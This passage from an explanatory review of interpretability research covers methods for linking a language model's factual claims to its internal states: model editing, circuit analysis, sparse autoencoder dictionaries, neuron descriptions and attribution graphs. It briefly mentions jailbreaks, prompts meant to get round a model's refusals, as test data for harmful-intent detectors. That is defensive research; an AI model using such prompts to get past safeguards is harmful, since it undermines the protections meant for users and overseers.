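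They then tested this idea by editing weights, which is the source of the example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Their method treats a weight matrix *W* in one MLP as a lookup table, in which a key vector *k* stands for the subject and a value vector *v* carries the facts retrieved about it. A search finds a *v* that makes the model answer "Rome". The method then changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues argue that knowing a fact differs from saying it, because knowledge carries over to new wordings. After the edit, the model also suggested places in Rome when they asked what was near the tower. Editing attention at the end of the prompt could also change the answer, but that change did not generalise.

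Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results barely predicted edit success for 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, so the success of the edits is weak evidence that tracing had found where the model stored the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3 per cent more.

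Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that layer can force a different answer, but it is poor evidence that the original claim depended on that layer. Tracing, by contrast, shows which states carry a fact during a run.

It is also doubtful how far the edits change what a model represents as true. The edit fails when a prompt starts from Rome. *But is it really in Rome* tested the same method and found that the edited model also still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the prompt started from Paris. After another edit changed a French actress's mother tongue to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her but "French" when it described her through one of her films.

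Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applied nine editing methods to four datasets and found that all nine failed on simple negation. Models edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as "English" also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The reversed experiment is stronger evidence, because a model might do badly on "is not" for other reasons. Editing with the statement that her language is *not* English still tended to make the model answer "English". The edits seem more like links between a name and a word than new beliefs.

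The damage grows when edits accumulate. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one after another and tested them under realistic conditions. All methods but one averaged 9.3 per cent success. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although measured edit success stayed at 100 per cent throughout.

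### Several circuits for one answer

Researchers often summarise the results of their interventions as a circuit, a part of the network that they take to perform a task. More than one circuit may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these, there were on average 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logical operations. Networks trained on several functions at once allowed fewer interpretations, so the ambiguity may be less severe in a model that performs many tasks.

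Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. But it matters for matching claims to beliefs if one circuit links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin, while another links Dallas directly to Austin, because they would support different explanations of the same claim.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to two nodes, A and B, that both copy an input, and an output that is on if either node is on. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does one with only B. These circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single nodes reveals how they differ from the full network. When the input is on, switching off A leaves the network's output on but turns off the output of the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both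 nodes always responds as the network does. In a large model, finding a set of interventions that singles out one circuit remains an open problem.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using the task about John and Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 per cent of the model's total, and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero.

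These are two different explanations of the same behaviour, but they aren't independent like the two rocks. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though roughly 93 per cent of the second circuit remained. A search over so many connections may also assemble a mechanism that the intact model doesn't rely on.

They also found a chain of three connections that a search removing one connection at a time would have missed. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. Accuracy alone can't show whether this resembles the additive model or the max model, since both still give the right word after any single removal.

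Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured margins. In one test, the question led from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer "Scar". Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run of the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and patched them into a run of the longer question. The intermediate answer, such as "Simba", came out ahead in 28 of 32 such tests on three small models, but never when Yavuz patched 12 random neurons instead.

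Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough to flip the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful tests, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip it.

Changing either subset could make the right answer wrong, so this isn't overdetermination, which requires that either subset alone could keep the answer right. The additive model gives the same result if its margin is smaller. With 3*a* + 2*b* − 4, the margin starts at 1, and removing either state makes it negative. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 tests where the original margin was below 4 and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

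### Effects that depend on content

Three questions are easily confused: whether a researcher can read a proposition from a state, whether the state affects the output, and whether it does so because of what it represents. Zahedi and colleagues decoded "Texas" at Gemma's answer position, but it had no effect there. Likewise, the features a probe finds need not be the ones that affect the answer.

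In another of Yavuz's experiments, neurons affected a model's answers without carrying relevant content. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, the selected neurons would seem to be part of the model's knowledge of capitals.

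But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from *other* capital questions, the margin barely changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. The model needed this signal to answer well, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

Testing whether an answer depends on what an internal state represents takes two replacements. If "Austin" depends on an internal state because that state represents Dallas as being in Texas, then patching in the corresponding state from a prompt about Fort Worth, which is also in Texas, should not change the answer. Patching in the state from a prompt about Oakland should change the answer to "Sacramento", not just weaken "Austin". Zahedi and colleagues got "Sacramento" by replacing Texas with California at the position of "Dallas", and general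 damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer.

The specific new answer matters because patching can also change a model's answer just by disrupting its computation. In Yavuz's tests on the *Lion King* type of question, activations from an unrelated question typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so disruption caused part of the shift from "Scar" to "Simba". But the matching patch also raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1, which is better evidence that the content of the patched activations contributed too.

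A patch can produce the predicted new answer and still mislead the researcher if it activates a dormant pathway, a route through the network that the model wasn't using in the original run. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this possibility, in which defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That reply is reasonable for someone who wants control, but matching a claim to an internal state requires knowing what the model did. So the researcher should also ablate the state in the original Dallas run, holding possible backups at their original values, and check that the margin for "Austin" falls.

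## Looking up active concepts in a precomputed dictionary

Patching and ablation can show whether "Austin" depends on a given state, but a researcher first has to pick a state worth testing. One way to find candidates is to compile a dictionary for the model in advance, in which each entry pairs a concept with a pattern of activation. To investigate a claim, the researcher looks up which entries were active when the model made it. Researchers usually compile the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

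### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites activations, usually from a single layer, as sums of a few features, and has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and gives every feature in the dictionary a strength:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The SAE learns the weights *w*ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ in training. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a feature counts as active if its strength is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features:

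*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. Multiplying by the length |*d*ᵢ| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The number λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity.

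*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. Some later dictionaries penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. Either way, the penalty favours directions that recur across many texts, because the SAE can then rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions are the concepts the model works with. But the loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and researchers have no list of a model's true features to check them against.

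### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't label it. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and describe what those passages have in common. A dictionary can have millions of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

Templeton and colleagues, who built dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, checked some of their labels partly by having another model rate how well a feature's label fitted about 1,000 passages that activated it, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The labels fitted passages with strong activations well and those with weak activations less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how often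 a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, which matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions from a feature being inactive.

The second check was to force a feature to a chosen strength and see what the model wrote. With the bridge feature set to ten times its usual maximum, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Finding the right label for a feature can take several experiments. One feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a computer program. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not a feature for typing errors in general. It also fired on other faults in code, such as division by zero. When the researchers forced it to be active on a correct program, the model reported an error that didn't exist. The label "errors in code" is therefore well supported, because it predicts both when the feature fires and what the feature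 does. Most labels in a large dictionary have not been tested this way.

### Looking up a claim

To look up a live claim, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Find the decisive token and a rival, such as "Austin" and "Sacramento".
2. Save the activation at the position where the model is about to write the decisive token, and preferably at earlier positions too.
3. Run the encoder on each saved activation and list the active features with their labels.
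4. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the logit margin with respect to the activation.
5. Score each feature by its activation times its effect on the margin.

The effect per unit of a feature is the gradient projected onto the feature's direction, so the score is

contribution = *f*ᵢ × (gradient · *d*ᵢ)

This is the gradient estimate for ablating the feature to zero. An imaginary case with three active features shows why the weighting matters:

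| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit, "Austin" over "Sacramento" | Contribution | Effect per unit, "Austin" over "Houston" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Capitals | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Texas | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

"City names" is the most active feature, but it does little to favour "Austin" over either rival. "Texas", the least active feature, contributes most to favouring "Austin" over "Sacramento". It contributes almost nothing against "Houston", because both cities are in Texas, and that preference comes mainly from "Capitals". A researcher who tries only one rival could easily miss one of the two features the answer depends on.

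Templeton and colleagues found the same gap between activity and influence in a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much ablating each feature changed the margin between "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are close to the steps a person would take. Ranked by activity alone, the Lakers feature came 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. The ten features with the largest effects included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest estimated contributions. When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if their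 influence depends on the question.

They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. With other rivals, the ranking turned up vaguer features related to trivia questions or geography. On other prompts, the influential features only described the input or the upcoming output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened before or after the one layer the dictionary covered. Like all gradient estimates, these can also miss backup and redundancy, so the researcher should then ablate the leading features.

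It is also worth estimating how much of the margin comes from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, by multiplying *x* − *x̂* by the gradient. If this remainder matters more than any feature on the list, the list is a poor guide to the claim.

### What the dictionary misses

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were notable in 2024 because earlier SAEs had mostly been trained on far smaller models. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of its features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million working features.

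Even so, many concepts were missing. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This is a problem for matching because dictionaries have the most gaps on obscure subjects, where models probably make more false claims.

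An activation can contain information about a concept that has no entry in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A lookup would list both features, and the reader would have to combine them.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem, called feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace a general one. The smallest Claude dictionary, with about a million features, had one San Francisco feature. The four-million-feature dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven. A concept's influence may then be divided among many features, none of which ranks high. Adding up the contributions of closely related features helps, but someone has to decide which ones belong together.

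Feature absorption is more misleading, because it stops a general feature from firing in just the cases where a more specific one fires. It results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents Dallas as *t* + *s*, where *t* is the direction for Texas and *s* is a perpendicular direction for everything else about Dallas, both of length 1. Two separate features can rebuild this activation at a penalty of 2λ. A single "Dallas" feature that points along *t* + *s* can rebuild it just as well at a penalty of about 1.41λ, since the length of *t* + *s* is √2. The SAE therefore reduces its penalty by letting the Dallas feature absorb the Texas direction. The "Texas" feature may still fire on "Waco", but at "Dallas" it would be missing from the list even if the model went on to use the Texas direction to reach "Austin". In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind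 listed absorption among several flaws and doubted that researchers could resolve them all, though they thought Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified loss, had made substantial progress on absorption.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next, because training starts from random weights and many dictionaries may do about equally well on the loss. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, warn against treating a dictionary as exhaustive, and cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs can learn different features from the same data. If one dictionary attributes "Austin" to a Texas feature and another to a feature for cities in the American South, the difference may come from the SAEs and not from the model. Where a second dictionary exists, repeating the lookup with it is an easy check.

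### Whether features do what their labels suggest

The most direct challenge to feature labels concerns features labelled as reasoning. Several research groups had given features this label because they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these features respond to words typical of such reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore". For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text.

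Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became more active. The range is wide partly because it includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations occurred in 23 to 66 per cent. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, which raises the figures. Even the lower range is a serious problem for anyone who trusts the labels without checking them.

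They tested 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. For each feature, a language model guessed what it detected, wrote texts that should activate it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they would not activate it. No feature passed the test. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was deliberately strict, and a feature could fail it and still be a fairly good indicator of reasoning. The result also leaves open whether models represent reasoning across many features at once.

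Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why SAEs might favour such cues. In their simplified model, an activation contains one fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a varied component spread over many other directions. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, a cue of strength 1 is reduced to 0.8. If the varied component also has a typical overall size of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them become zero. Ma and colleagues proved a bound which implies that, on average, at most about 5 per cent of the varied component's squared size remains. Real SAEs learn their own directions, so this shows how the bias could arise but not how large it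 is.

The same worry applies to simpler labels. A feature labeled "capitals" might activate on the word "capital" but not when the user asks which city a state's government is in. A researcher should test such rewordings before using the feature to match a claim to a belief.

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a task that people already care about, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. They trained detectors on SAE features and ordinary linear probes on the full activations, then tested both on datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even its training data. Detectors with about 20 features did well on the kinds of request they were trained on but distinctly worse on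 others. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes again did worse on unfamiliar requests. The SAE had apparently discarded relevant information, which a dictionary lookup can't recover. The team gave SAE research lower priority afterwards, though it found SAEs useful for noticing accidental differences between datasets, such as requests that ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAEs to other probing methods did not consistently improve results, and that simpler methods could also find faults in datasets.

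These tests don't settle whether SAEs are good at suggesting candidates. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that if someone only wants to discover features, it matters little that a probe trained for a known concept detects it better. It adds that testing every concept at the same layer may be unfair to SAEs, because a model might represent some concepts in a simple form only at another layer. The argument about discovery is reasonable for a lookup, which is mainly a discovery tool, but a lookup still has to find the features that matter.

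Jørgensen and Hansen reported evidence in favour of SAEs in May 2026. SAEs had done poorly at steering a model towards a topic on an earlier benchmark, AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels were partly responsible. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts, to look for features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that fired on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, amplified each feature and had a language model rate the resulting texts for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic.

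On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but below asking for the topic in the prompt. The features had also been screened for their effect on the output, but skipping that step made little difference. So features that were active on a topic usually also led the model to write about it, which is good evidence for the labels in this selected group but weaker evidence for the label of an average dictionary entry. Turning a feature up can also activate a dormant pathway, so a successful steering test doesn't show that the feature contributed to any earlier claim.

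### Features for known and unknown subjects

Some features matter for a claim even though they don't represent its content. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other subject as one it can recall facts about. They conclude that this recognition plays a key part in whether the model hallucinates (makes up an answer).

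The directions affect behaviour as well as tracking it. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on the activations of a base model, yet changing the directions in the chat version of that model affected whether it refused to answer. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. In an initial analysis of that mechanism, they found that the directions interfere with attention heads that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt.

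If a model names the wrong team for an obscure athlete and a lookup shows that the "unknown subject" feature is active, the model is more likely to be guessing than to hold a false belief about the athlete. An active "known subject" feature is harder to interpret, because the model may recognise the athlete's name and answer confidently without having any information about the team. Neither feature identifies a proposition about the athlete, but either can change how plausible it is that the model holds one.

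### From a list of concepts to a proposition

A list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. If a lookup lists "Dallas", "Houston" and "larger", the model might represent either city as the larger one.

A list of active features also omits the model's attitude toward the concepts they represent. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, one of the active features represented AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They warn against inferring that the model has malicious goals, since it might use such a feature to explain that it is harmless.

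It would be hard to solve this with a larger dictionary that gives each proposition its own feature. For 10,000 cities, there are about 100 million propositions of the form "A is larger than B", while the largest Claude dictionary had about 12 million live features for everything. Models also may not store content this way. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues against the strong form of the idea that a network has a single dedicated feature for each property of its input, and a dedicated feature for a whole proposition would be even less likely.

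A lookup can narrow the search. If "Texas" and "capitals" contribute strongly to "Austin", then "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" are candidate beliefs. But a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could also pass through a Texas feature and produce the same list. The researcher still has to write out the candidate propositions and test them, for instance by patching in states from prompts about Fort Worth and Oakland. Ablating the Texas feature would show that the answer depends on that direction, but not that the direction represents the complete proposition.

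### Training once, looking up many times

The main advantage of a dictionary is that the compute-heavy work is done in advance. For a fixed model, the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, and Templeton and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to need proportionally more data. Covering other layers requires training more SAEs. Once the dictionary is trained, a researcher can look up any claim without collecting the examples of each concept that a probe would require, and may find concepts that nobody thought to search for.

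The amount of computation a lookup takes depends on the size of the dictionary. Ma and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features for Gemma-3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 numbers. Running the encoder on one activation takes about 42 million multiplications, or around 1 per cent of what the model needs to process a token. A dictionary of 34 million features at the same width would take about 86 billion, some 20 times what the model needs, though a researcher who examines only decisive tokens would rarely have to do this computation. Ranking the features by contribution also takes a backward pass, and ablating them takes a new run of the model for each feature.

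Many researchers don't need to train a dictionary themselves, because Neuronpedia, a public website, offers dictionaries for open models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. For a proprietary model, only people with access to its activations can train or use one.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAE dictionaries largely because the model's own neurons seemed hard to interpret. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment on GPT-2 in which GPT-4 tried to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Templeton and colleagues rated random SAE features as much easier to interpret than random neurons, and found that 82 per cent of the features they checked had no close counterpart among the neurons in earlier layers.

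In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find the best-known examples of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, in an image model from the 2010s. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation, summarised by the news site Newsroom America (2026), is that it detected a V shape common to both.

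Cammarata argues that many other odd combinations arise because neurons branch out from one job into neighbouring ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Roughly 90 per cent of these cases had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

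Researchers disagreed about the essay. Newsroom America reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's estimate could be right even if most neurons are interpretable, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know how billions of connections produce an answer.

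In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, provided more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so a researcher can concentrate on the strong ones. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random, and it is much simpler to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from one about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

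Neurons have an advantage for matching because they are part of the model itself. They need no training, discard no information and don't depend on the random seed used to train an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and used them to trace circuits. If this holds widely, a lookup could start from a permanent list of neuron descriptions.

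The list would still contain concepts, not propositions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) described neurons by what they add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted "John" both when the model had to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it had to name the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who knew only that this neuron had contributed to "John" couldn't tell which of the two facts the answer depended on.

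## Tracing a claim back through the network with attribution graphs

A dictionary lookup lists active features, and an attribution graph adds the connections between them. The graph starts from the logit of one chosen token on one prompt and goes back through the layers to the words of the prompt, showing which features raised or lowered that logit and which earlier features activated those. The best-known version comes from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and the second paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

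### Replacing the MLPs

Influence is hard to trace through a model's MLPs because they are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the same input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. It therefore imitates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only describes what an activation contains and doesn't make influence easier to trace through the MLP.

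Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream *x* at its own layer:

strength = JumpReLU(*w* · *x*)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. An active feature can add to the MLP output at its own layer and every later layer, with a separate direction for each. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at a given layer is the sum of what features at that layer and earlier ones add there. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

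Letting features write across layers makes attribution graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another from layer to layer, and the shorter graph omits this reinforcement. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism. In the title of a post, Lange and colleagues claim more generally that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses edits to facts to locate knowledge in attribution graphs, cites the post.

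A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all its MLPs and its attention left unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues built one from a small 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easy tokens is probably higher. Even so, a graph of the plain replacement model would often explain an answer that the original didn't give.

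For each prompt they therefore build a *local* replacement model, with two changes:

1. They add the transcoder's error back in. At every layer and position, an error node supplies the difference between the true MLP output and the estimate.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.

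The local model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that both models reach the output by the same steps.

### How an edge gets its weight

After the freezing, the only nonlinear parts left are the features' own thresholds. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

edge weight = strength of the source × weight from source to target

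The weight from a source to a target is the sum of every direct route between them, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If other features add 0.9, the token embeddings add 0.3, the error nodes add 0.6 and another feature subtracts 0.3, the total is 3.5. This is above the "Texas" feature's threshold of 1, so the feature becomes active at a strength of 3.5, of which "Dallas" contributes 2.

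Edges into the final logit work the same way, and a researcher can also trace a graph back from a probe's reading instead of a token. Direct effects are exactly linear here, unlike in the gradient estimate for ablation, but this linearity is a property of the local replacement model.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence can't be traced back past them. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", about 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37 per cent came from the prompt.

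### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The pruning program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of weights, *A*² gives the influence along paths of two steps, *A*³ along paths of three, and the total is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

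where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, suppose the logit for "Austin" takes 60 per cent of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40 per cent directly from "Texas", while "say Austin" takes half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. That typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that lowers "Austin" can rank as high as one that raises it.

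The researchers then label the surviving features and group them by hand into supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers put all three in one supernode. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

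Labelling by hand also leads to mistakes. While studying addition, the team at first thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Such errors matter for matching because two candidate propositions may differ only in how someone labelled a feature.

### Testing the graph in the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues test it on the original model. They multiply the strengths of a group of features by a chosen factor and apply the change over a range of layers. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at their new values, then run the later layers. They usually freeze the attention patterns here too.

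Some of the predicted effects are guaranteed because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. If one feature writes in a direction that a second feature reads within the chosen range of layers, suppressing the first must weaken the second. Effects further along, above all on the model's answer, are the real test of the graph's predictions. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to *negative* multiples of their original strength, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They also tended to use the range of layers with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore good evidence for the direction of an effect, but weak evidence for its size.

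They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the results agreed well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

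### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features in the graph into groups including "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promoted the output "Austin", partly through "say Austin" and partly through direct edges. "Dallas" also had direct positive edges to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

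The researchers fixed the groups before measuring the effect of changing them. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't names of capitals.

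For the swap, they first made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same structure, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features for places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the mechanism.

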